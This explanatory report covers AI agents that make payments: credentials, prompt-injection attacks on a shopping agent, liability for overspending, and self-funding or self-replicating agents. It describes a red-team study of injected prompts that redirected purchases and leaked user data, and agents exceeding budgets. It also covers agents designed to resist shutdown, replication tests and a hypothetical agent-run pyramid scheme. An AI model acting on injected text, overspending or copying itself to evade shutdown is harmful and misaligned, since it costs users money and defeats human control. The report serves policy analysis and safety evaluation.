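If copies of an agent share a key, the principal can give them one budget, but the seller can't tell which copy made a purchase, and cancelling the key after one copy malfunctions would stop all of them. If each copy has its own key, the principal can cancel one key without stopping the other copies, but a person won't want to approve 1,000 mandates. The main agent could pass parts of its own mandate to the copies, but AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents.

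Sharing an open mandate among copies of an agent could also lead to overspending. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to use the same mandate for several purchases at once, but payment firms can reject the extra purchases and don't have to. If the firms let every purchase through, 1,000 copies sharing one $200 mandate could spend up to $200,000, unless the card's own limit stopped them.

A simpler design would give the copies no payment credentials. They would ask one payment service, running ordinary code, to buy things for them. That service would hold the mandate, track the $50 budget and record which copy requested each purchase. An outsider would then have one lasting agent to identify, and the principal could still find a faulty copy from the service's records.

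A bank that used SAFR could do something similar by registering the payment service, but it would also need to remove agents from the registry once they stopped running. Singapore's MetaComp launched a KYA framework in April 2026 that covers an agent from deployment to decommissioning, according to Blockhead (2026). In a system with millions of short-lived copies, the list of cancelled agents could soon be much longer than the list of active ones.

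### An agent whose model changes overnight

A developer can replace the AI model inside an agent without changing its name, key or owner. An AP2 mandate would still work because it is tied to the key. Visa's protocol would still recognise the agent, and an ERC-8004 entry would keep the good reviews that customers had given the old model.

This matters because some models are much less reliable than others, as Visa's shopping test showed. If an agent switched to a worse model, its old record would not reliably predict how well it would handle its next purchase, even though nobody had lied about who owned the agent.

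A credential could include the model's version and stop working when the version changes. But a developer who buys model calls from another company may see only a product name, and that company can update the model behind that name. The seller could use trusted hardware to prove which model ran, as in A402, but few agents use such hardware. Developers also often change instructions, tools and models, so cancelling the credential after every minor update would be a nuisance.

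SAFR would catch a change of model only if the registry recorded the model and the institution could verify which one was running. A bank doesn't need to identify the customer again, because the customer hasn't changed. Retesting the agent and lowering its spending limit until it passes would be more proportionate. Short expiry times on AP2 mandates also help, because a new model has much less opportunity to act under a mandate that lasts an hour than under one that lasts a year.

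### A redirected agent with a valid credential

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent follows them, every identity check may still pass, because the agent is the registered one, its principal is the one named in the credential, and its signature is genuine.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a red-team study of AP2, in which researchers attacked the system to find its weaknesses. They built a working shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's toolkit for building agents. Simple prompts could reliably make the agent favour the attacker's products in its rankings or disclose sensitive user data.

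The mandates didn't prevent this because the attacks targeted the model's choices and its access to data, not the signatures. A user who approves the final cart may see an ordinary product at an ordinary price, with no sign that the agent passed over a better one. The study shows that a signed mandate is weak evidence that the agent made a sound recommendation. However, it tested only one agent, built on one model and using AP2's early design, so it doesn't show how often other agents would fail.

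AP2's current documentation assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented and treats every AI model in the system as a potential attacker, so ordinary code outside the model must enforce the limits. In the trainers example, a hijacked agent could do little worse than buy the approved shoes from the approved shop at a slightly higher price.

Compute purchases are harder to limit in this way because the agent may not know in advance what it will need. A mandate listing exact products and sellers would have blocked the weather data purchase in Kaliski's demonstration. One for "data from any seller, up to $50" would have allowed it, but also let a malicious seller take the whole $50. A compromise might allow any listed seller up to $50 in total, but only $1 for a new one. When a purchase doesn't clearly fit the limits, AP2 lets the seller ask the user to return and approve it.

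SAFR could also block an unusual payment, but how well this works depends on how an institution installs it. The agent can produce the governance envelope itself, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. A redirected agent that writes its own envelope might give a plausible but false reason for the payment. A gateway has access to the real recipient and amount, although it may not have the agent's reason for paying. Rules based on the recipient and amount are safer than rules that rely on the agent's explanation.

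A good reputation can make hijacking worse, because an attacker gains more from an agent that sellers trust with $5,000 than from a new one with a $5 limit. Skyfire's token would also lead an investigator to the principal, who may have had nothing to do with the attack. The credential's validity does not determine who bears the loss.

### Paying without giving a name

The objection to tying every small payment to a named person is that the payments reveal what the person is doing. A card statement might show only a $10 payment to a data company, but a record of the 1,000 one-cent requests covered by that payment could show that the person's agent had looked up a disease, then a clinic, then bankruptcy law. Sellers could combine such records into a detailed history, and a thief could steal them.

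On a public blockchain, anyone who learns the name linked to a wallet address can read all that wallet's past and future payments. An agent can use a new address for each seller, but this makes it harder to build a reputation, and the transfers that fund the addresses may still connect them.

Supporters of digital credentials reply that an agent can prove a fact about its principal without revealing the name. AP2 uses a method called selective disclosure. For each piece of information, the issuer of the credential computes

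*h = H(salt, label, value)*,

where the salt is a long random string, and then signs the list of hashes. Suppose a bank issues a credential with the customer's name, address and the statement "a bank has verified this person". The agent gives the seller the signed list and reveals the salt, label and value for that statement only. The seller recomputes the hash and finds it in the list. It can see that the bank signed the statement, but the name remains hidden. Without the salt, the seller could hash a list of common names and look for a match.

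AP2 also requires agents to reveal only the limits that matter for a purchase. If a user has approved three shops, each should see only its own name on the list. The shop doesn't need to see the user's maximum price, which it could use to charge more. That price is in the payment mandate, but a shop that processes its own payments might see it anyway, because AP2 lets one company perform both roles.

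Sellers may still be able to link a customer's purchases when the name is hidden. In one AP2 sample, the user's card credential reveals the last four digits of the card, the card network and a credential ID. If the ID stays the same, sellers can recognise a returning customer and compare records with each other. To prevent this, the issuer could provide a batch of single-use credentials or use newer cryptography that produces a different proof each time, but either would make the system more complicated.

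The issuer would normally still know the name and could give it to a court. Investigators would see this as an advantage, because they could still identify a criminal who was anonymous to the seller. People who distrust the issuer or the government would see it as a weakness. But it is a better compromise than giving every seller a name for a one-cent purchase, and most compute sellers have no legal duty to collect names. A US bank does have that duty, so a proof that hid the customer's name from the bank would not satisfy its customer identification program (CIP).

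## Who answers for a purchase that goes wrong

A valid credential can show which agent made a purchase and for whom, but it doesn't settle who pays if the purchase was a mistake. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend at most $200 on GPU rental, at $2 an hour for each GPU, and the agent commits $4,000. This could happen in several ways:

- **Ambiguous instruction.** The user wrote "up to $200 for GPUs". The agent took this to mean $200 for each GPU and rented 20 of them for 100 hours.
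- **Model error.** The user clearly asked for one GPU and set a total of $200, but the agent ordered 2,000 hours instead of 100.
- **Malicious page.** Hidden text on a fake rental site convinced the agent that its user had approved $4,000. The agent paid and got nothing.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law can't hold an agent responsible for a loss. The user, the seller, a payment firm or the company that built the agent has to cover it instead. Which of them pays depends partly on contract law and partly on how the agent paid.

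### Whether the contract binds the user

In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 covers contracts made online. It uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14, as enacted in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes*, 2025), lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with an individual. New York hasn't adopted UETA but has a similar statute, and the law firm Proskauer discusses both in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

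Likewise, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract in interstate or foreign commerce doesn't lose its force solely because electronic agents took part, so long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The user therefore can't escape the $4,000 contract just by showing that no human saw it. But neither statute makes every order binding. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, and E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable to someone. UETA's drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, and their official comments allowed courts to adapt if AI made programs autonomous.

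The user could also argue that the order was a mistake. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 2,000 instead of 100, if the website gave no chance to correct it. The section doesn't obviously cover a mistake by the individual's own software. Ordinary contract law mainly excuses a one-sided mistake when the other party knew or should have known of it. A GPU company that gets $4,000 orders every day would have no reason to suspect a mistake, unless the agent had mentioned its $200 budget while asking for prices.

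In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. A crypto exchange had reversed automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer for the trader who stood to gain knew when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable. That approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer may never have written a rule about GPU prices.

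The fake rental site is the easiest case in contract law, because a victim of fraud can cancel the contract. But cancelling only helps if the user can find the fraudster.

### Why software isn't an agent in the legal sense

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Its comments apply the same rule to programs that malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

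If a human assistant with a $200 limit ordered $4,000 of GPU time, the employer could try to recover the loss from the assistant. If the order didn't bind the employer, the seller could usually sue the assistant for claiming authority they didn't have. An AI agent has no such legal duties and owns nothing, so when it exceeds its instructions, the user and the seller each have one fewer party to sue.

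Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a human agent can also bind a principal to a purchase the principal did not permit, if the principal's own words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. A court could apply this doctrine to software by analogy. It might then find that a user who gave an AI agent a card with a $10,000 limit had signalled to sellers that the agent could spend that much, even if the user had told the agent in a private chat to spend less.

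That argument would fail if the seller could read the limit. Mandates can serve as evidence of what the user allowed, but they involve a trade-off. Hiding the user's maximum from the seller stops the seller from raising its price, but also leaves it with no reason to question an order above that maximum.

### Who loses first

The means of payment determines who is short of money while everyone argues:

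| Paid with | Who loses first | Unclear instruction or model error | Malicious page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card | The user, when the money leaves the account | Probably no refund from the bank | Strong claim if a thief used the card, weaker if the agent paid |
| Consumer credit card | The card issuer, until the bill is due | Dispute before paying, but probably lose | Good claim for non-delivery |
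| Company card | The company, or its issuer until the bill is due | Whatever the card contract allows | Chargeback for non-delivery |
| Stablecoin wallet, no limit | The user, within seconds | Ask the seller, or sue | Very little in practice |
| Stablecoin wallet, enforced $200 limit | The user, up to $200 | Dispute over any unpaid balance | Very little, but at most $200 is gone |

If the seller is genuine, the user usually does best to cancel quickly. If the user notices the 20 GPUs after ten hours, they have used $400 of GPU time and $3,600 is still in dispute. The seller can rent the machines to somebody else, and contract law generally wouldn't let it claim the whole $3,600 without trying to.

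#### Debit cards

Regulation E, a federal rule, protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. The definition in eCFR covers transfers that someone other than the consumer initiated "without actual authority" and that brought the consumer no benefit. It excludes a transfer by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", such as a card, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

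The user could be liable for the $4,000 payment however a court classifies the agent. If the agent is merely a tool, the user initiated the payment. If the company running the agent counts as the person who initiated it, the user still gave that company the card. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when, for example, a relative they gave their card to spends more than they allowed, and an agent ignoring a $200 limit seems very similar.

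The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) also concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its members have a stake in that conclusion, since they would otherwise have to cover many of these losses, but the wording of the rule does seem to support it when the cause is a vague instruction or a model error. Klungness and colleagues, however, consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises its payments, and what happens if the agent then violates its instructions.

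A malicious page could lead to two different legal results. If it tricks the agent into revealing the card number and a thief then charges $4,000, the commentary treats the charge as unauthorised because the thief got the card details by fraud. The user would normally lose no more than $50 if they reported the theft promptly. If the agent itself pays the fake seller, the bank can argue that the user's own tool sent the money. The difference seems hard to justify, since the theft is the same to the user.

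#### Credit cards and company cards

A credit card user can dispute a charge before paying the bill. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel, but not for charter flights. The pilot bought about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights anyway. A federal appeals court held the company liable because nothing had alerted the fuel sellers to the restriction. A user whose agent exceeded a $200 limit that the seller didn't know about would probably be liable for the same reason.

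Cardholders have a separate right to dispute charges for goods or services that never arrived. This helps against the fake rental site, but not against a company that provided 2,000 hours of GPU time.

Card networks also run a dispute procedure, the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back through the seller's bank. It covers debit and company cards too. Accepted grounds include fraud, non-delivery and an incorrect amount. A purchase made because an agent misunderstood its user doesn't fit any of these very well. The seller can contest a chargeback with evidence such as the order and its usage logs.

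Honest sellers have reason to worry about chargebacks. A user could spend $4,000 running 20 GPUs for 100 hours, then blame the agent and ask for the money back. If the bank believed the user, the seller would lose the $4,000 and couldn't recover the computing time. Irreversible payments protect the seller from this, but they also prevent a buyer from reversing a payment the agent made by mistake.

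American Express wants to go further than the general rules. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a system called ACE, which is meant to check that an agent's purchase matches what the user intended and to extend the company's card protections to that purchase. American Express issues many of its own cards and runs the network, so it can offer this without persuading thousands of banks to agree.

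Companies have fewer legal protections than consumers. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and the Truth in Lending Act exempts most business credit. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges also covers business credit cards, but a company with at least ten employee cards can agree to waive it. The company is the principal even if an employee wrote the agent's instruction, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the money under its card contract or through a chargeback.

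A virtual card or token with a $200 limit avoids most of this trouble. The issuer would decline the $4,000 charge without having to work out whether the user, the model or a malicious page caused it.

#### Stablecoin wallets

If the agent pays $4,000 in USDC from a wallet with no limit, the user has no issuing bank to ask for a chargeback. Klungness and colleagues add that nobody has extended Regulation E's protections to crypto payments. A genuine GPU company might refund the unused hours to keep a customer. A fraudster would probably move the money before a court could order Circle to freeze it.

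However, an irreversible transfer doesn't give the recipient a right to keep the money. *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (Tarbert, 2026), written testimony to Congress, distinguishes a blockchain's technical finality from legal finality, which depends on commercial law, contracts and insolvency law. It cites a Coinbase Institute example in which a bankruptcy trustee can claw back even a transfer over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. A court could likewise order a GPU seller to return the $4,000 in a new transfer. But the user would need the seller's name to sue, and a wallet address often doesn't reveal it.

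A $200 limit prevents most of the loss if software outside the model enforces it on the whole wallet, not just on each session.

An agent can commit to paying more than its payment limit allows. If it signed up for 2,000 hours payable in instalments, the wallet would stop paying at $200, but the user might still owe the remaining $3,800. The seller would struggle to collect this if it had only a wallet address, but not if it had the user's account details. Paying for each hour separately avoids the problem, since the user owes nothing more once the agent stops buying.

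### Making the principal pay for everything

The simplest rule is to make the principal responsible for whatever the agent buys. The seller would know whom to bill, and nobody would have to work out why a model ordered 2,000 hours of compute.

The rule also fits how accounts already work. Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken (2026) note in *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* that identifiable people and companies still open and hold financial accounts. They advise financial firms to ask what a customer's AI tool may do, but not to treat the tool as the customer.

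Principals also decide how much money an agent can access. They would have less reason to set a low limit if someone else covered every loss.

Supporters can add that principals could insure themselves. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends with a $3,800 overspend. The expected loss is

$3,800 / 10,000 = $0.38 per task,

which a company could easily cover with a small premium. The difficulty for an insurer is that failures may not be independent. If a faulty model update made thousands of agents overspend on the same afternoon, a premium based on past losses could be far too low.

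One objection is that users can't foresee what their agents will do. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, makes this objection in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), which she summarizes as "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The objection is strongest when the model makes an error despite a clear instruction from the user. Even then, the user can cap the cost without predicting how the agent will fail. But many people will hand an agent their ordinary card without knowing that safer options exist.

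The developer has far more control than the user over how often the agent fails. In Visa's shopping test, the models' average failure rate was more than twice that of the best model, and no user could have fixed that. At the same one-in-10,000 failure rate, a developer's agents would overspend 100 times in a million tasks, at a total cost of $380,000. If the developer had to pay that, it would gain by spending $100,000 to halve the failure rate. If users pay instead, each faces an expected cost of 38 cents per task, and the developer may not bother to reduce failures.

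This is a good argument for making developers pay for part of the loss, but not all of it. A developer that paid for every disputed purchase would also pay for users' careless instructions and made-up complaints, and would probably make its agents ask for approval constantly. Some developers also only publish a model and never deal with the person who later builds an agent on it.

#### Chains of agents

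The principal is harder to identify when agents hire each other. Suppose the user's assistant asks a compute broker's agent to find GPUs, with the message "budget: 200". The broker's agent reads this as 200 hours and rents a cluster of ten GPUs at $20 an hour, which costs $4,000.

The seller will probably bill the broker, whose agent placed the order. The broker will want the user to pay, and the user will blame whoever built the assistant. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, raised a similar question at a June hearing, according to *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), from Rep. Foster's office. If an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make, she asked, "who is a consumer in that situation?"

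Ordinary business contracts could assign much of the liability. A broker that sells a service could be liable to its customer for its own software's errors, as a human broker would be, and could then make a claim against its suppliers. Each company would need records of the messages it received, since the whole dispute here is about a missing dollar sign.

### Sharing the loss with developers and platforms

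A US user would currently have trouble recovering the $3,800 from a developer. Product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, and a developer's terms of service usually limit the developer's liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money wasted on renting a GPU.

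Under the terms of Robinhood, a brokerage, the user bears all the risk of an agent's orders. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes the safeguards in Robinhood's accounts for agents, which keep the money separate, let customers set hard spending limits and have a button that shuts off the agent. The limits make these terms easier to defend.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill called the AI AGENT Act. As summarised by Sen. Warner's office (2026), the draft would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary must act in the client's interest, so this duty could help a customer whose agent chose an expensive GPU company because that company was paying the agent's developer. It is less clear that the duty would cover an honest error,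 because fiduciaries aren't normally liable for every mistake.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 3 September 2026. It would require agents to meet security standards from NIST (Nair, 2026). If the bill passes, a user might have a better claim against a developer that ignored those standards and left its agent open to malicious web pages.

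Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The scheme doesn't cover card or crypto payments. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when the fraudster tricks an AI agent instead. It isn't clear that a rule about deceived consumers covers someone who never saw the scam.

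Card networks have a narrower approach that might work better for agents. Since 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in an American shop has generally fallen on whichever side hadn't adopted chip cards. Under a similar rule for agents, a platform that recorded a user's $200 limit but let the agent spend $4,000 would owe the extra $3,800. A seller that could see the limit and ignored it would also be liable for the excess, and a user who set no limit would bear the loss.

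Such a rule would depend on records of limits and payments, so nobody would need to explain the model's reasoning. It would also give platforms a strong reason to offer limits that work. Banks couldn't apply it yet in many cases, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a bank industry panel's discussion of this problem.

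### Congress, the banks and California

The House Financial Services Committee discussed agents' payments on 2 September 2026, at a general hearing on economic growth. *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), the committee's staff memo, lists the presidents of Circle, the New York Stock Exchange and the Florida Bankers Association among the witnesses. In written testimony, Tarbert, Circle's president, argued that agents can start transactions within limits set by humans, but that humans are still accountable and should be.

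PYMNTS reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, argued that finance needs a legally traceable person behind each agent. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether the smart contracts that might govern agents' stablecoin payments need more work, and Tarbert agreed that they do. The GPU seller could bill the traceable person, but Foster's proposal doesn't determine whether that person could pass the loss to a developer or a bank.

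In June, Foster and Representative Brad Sherman also led a letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to clarify the responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and agents when agents trade for investors, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Rep. Foster's office, 2026). The same month, Warner wrote to urge the Treasury to bring interested parties together to develop clearer rules for agents in finance, according to *Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand and Develop Rules Around Agentic AI* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

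Banks have since started to assign liability to their customers. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major banks were finding agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had broken the bank's terms by sharing their passwords. By late November, large US banks were rewriting those terms to make customers fully liable for an AI assistant's incorrect transfers, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo was among them.

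The new terms soon attracted attention. PYMNTS published *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) on 7 December. The next day, its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

Banks can't settle the matter by contract alone, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. The new terms add little if the law already treats the agent's $4,000 debit payment as authorised, and they can't make the customer pay more than the law allows if the payment is unauthorised. Much therefore depends on whether giving an agent a card counts as furnishing the card to a person. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect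 disputes over agents to reach the courts.

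## Agents with no responsible person, and identity checks by cloud providers

Banks can make a customer pay for an agent's mistakes only if the agent has a customer behind it. In principle, an agent could hold its own keys, earn money and rent the computers it runs on after the person who started it had died, lost interest or disappeared. A seller with an unpaid bill, or someone the agent had defrauded, would then have nobody to pursue.

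Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

1. A sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, compute and money.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs but depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
3. The agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them faster than anyone can shut the copies down.
4. The agent also changes its own code and methods as markets and platforms' rules change.

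Qu and colleagues accept that no agent has reached level 4, but an agent can lose its responsible person at any level. If the owner of an agent on a prepaid server dies, the agent keeps running with nobody responsible for it until the credit runs out.

### Who paid for the self-funding agents

The most widely discussed attempt is Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026. The project's GitHub page, Conway Research's *Automaton*, advertises an AI that can earn its own existence "without needing a human". The software creates an Ethereum wallet when it first runs. It can then spend stablecoins on servers, model calls and domain names from Conway Cloud, the project's own marketplace. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, and at zero it stops. An agent with money to spare can rent a server for a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet.

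A person still has to start the agent. The creator enters a first instruction and their wallet address in the setup program, and gets commands for reading the agent's logs and adding money. The page doesn't list a command for stopping the agent, but a creator who runs it on their own computer can end the program. If it runs on Conway Cloud, Conway can switch off the server.

Wen also paid for much of the early activity. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Wen loaded $1,000 of server credits at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and maxed out personal credit cards trying to keep up. At least at first, then, agents meant to operate without humans depended on the credit of a person whom a bank had identified. Wen said thousands of agents were running but was vague about which made money.

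Christopher (2026) writes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that Conway Cloud doesn't ask its customers for an account or identity check, and that nobody has verified whether it can deliver at meaningful scale. Like BlockRun, Conway Cloud resells other companies' models and presumably has an account with them or with another reseller.

Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong of the Phala Network launched in 2024, went further in putting agents beyond human control. Its agents run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), the sealed areas of a processor that A402 also uses, and raise money by issuing their own crypto tokens. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent can start two new agents once its tokens are worth $500,000, calculated as the token's price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens, and that its token holders vote on what the new agents will be like. An agent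 with a billion tokens would reach that threshold at a price of $0.0005 each, even if it had very little money to spend.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) claims that no human can intervene to stop these agents. This seems too strong, because a TEE can prevent the computer's owner from reading the agent's keys but not from turning the computer off. The agent would then survive only if it could restart on another machine. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) also describes a less independent arrangement for these agents, in which the principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus.

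Other projects are more modest. Autonomys' *An AI agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* describes an agent that relies on users' donations of USDC to top up its compute credits. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presents Sovra, a cartoonist agent, as proof that "sovereign" agents already exist, but Sovra was built by EigenCloud, a company that can easily be identified.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

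Qu and colleagues' test for a self-funding agent is whether its expected income, *E[R]*, covers its costs:

*E[R]* ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One model costs about $1 an hour to run, according to its developer. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for everything else. The blogging platform probably paid the $200 into an account in somebody's name.

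The most famous success came from speculation. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025), someone gave Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, a wallet containing a meme token. The chatbot promoted the token, which helped raise the value to over $1 million. Few agents could repeat this, and Qu and colleagues consider agents that depend on meme tokens fragile. Trading is also less automated than its promoters suggest. Of ten crypto investment projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), five offered only advice or simulated trades.

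Agents are getting better at ordinary paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects, the best agent produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Finding work that an agent can do is no longer the main obstacle to earning money, though the index doesn't subtract the agent's running costs, and a freelance platform may require a person's name before it pays.

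Even a profitable agent will often have someone behind it. Qu and colleagues expect developers to begin with agents that share a wallet with them or pay them a cut, because developers make money from these agents. Investigators can try to trace that money. An agent that keeps all its income leaves no such payments to trace, but fewer people have a reason to build one.

### Tests of self-replication

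An agent would need to copy itself onto new machines to outlast attempts to shut it down. *RepliBench*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the skills this requires, such as getting money and compute, installing a copy and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and the researchers used it to test five leading models.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, setting up suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the know your customer (KYC) test completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or nine if only the hardest version of each counts. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, that chance is

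1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

which exceeds 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%. Ten attempts may be realistic for setting up a server. They are less realistic for an identity check, because a bank that has caught one false application can look harder at the next.

The institute used simulated services for many of the tasks and tested the skills separately. A model that fails an essential task probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the skills.

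The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting compute and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

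Identity checks may be a weaker obstacle now than they were in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, both list them among the obstacles models face. But both appear to rely on RepliBench, whose makers expected later models to score substantially better on its KYC test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, calls the evidence on replication conflicting and finds that no study has shown an agent sustaining the whole process in realistic conditions without human help.

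An agent might not need to buy compute at all. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported tests at Anthropic of whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as TV boxes. One small model could run on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Small models still made mistakes when they had to combine all the steps, but the larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

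By one estimate, such a program would take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Closing a single account or data centre would not stop it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also considers agents that take over computers, whether a criminal releases them or they act on their own. Security experts told Live Science that the largest models are too big to spread unnoticed and that criminals using AI are the more immediate worry (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). The point about size applies less to the small models in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic had found no fully uncontrolled replicator, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026). *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) also describes full escape as hypothetical, although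 AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other people's computers.

### Does cryptocurrency make agents more dangerous?

Marino and Juels argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can do kinds of harm that an agent with a bank account or card can't. In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They describe three dangers:

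- Autonomy. Nobody can easily halt the agent's payments or delete the contract, which could go on taking victims' money after the agent itself has stopped.
- Anonymity. Investigators may not be able to trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent is behind it.
- Automaticity. A smart contract pays suppliers automatically once they deliver, so they don't have to trust the buyer. An honest compute seller might supply a dangerous agent without knowing that its customer was software.

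Mistakes are also hard to undo. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to send someone a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objections that exchanges identify their customers, blockchain records are public, and stablecoin issuers such as Circle can freeze tokens. They reply that an agent could use weakly regulated exchanges, other stablecoins or services that hide where money came from. It could, but each option makes it harder to buy from sellers that want USDC and screen wallets.

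Another objection is that people already commit these crimes with crypto, and agents only change who commits them. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate at a far larger scale, make unexpected errors, and seek money as a step towards almost any goal. The argument about scale is convincing. Agents without a responsible person also differ from human criminals because the threat of prison doesn't deter software.

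Automaton set off a similar argument. Christopher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". Buterin wants Ethereum to provide limits on them instead. The software executive Nader Dabit defended the project as the sort of experiment that has always moved crypto forward. Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in public, where others can watch them.

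Automaton's written rules require the agent to earn money honestly and to shut down rather than harm anyone. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that such rules don't prove an agent will behave well, especially when it is about to run out of money. It also rejects the argument that harmful agents will lose customers and go out of business. That argument is particularly weak for fraud, because a fraudster doesn't need repeat customers.

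COAI Research also asks who is responsible when such an agent causes harm, since its creator can inspect the logs but doesn't have to intervene, and the software's licence disclaims any warranty. The disclaimer may protect Wen against people who use the code, but it doesn't bind a stranger whom the agent defrauds. The obvious person to sue would be whoever started the agent, if the victim could find them.

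Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize the agent's money while the people who enabled or profited from the agent remained liable. They also consider giving agents a limited legal personality, with compulsory insurance or a bond. Victims could then sue the agent, but they warn that people might use this legal status to shift their liability onto it.

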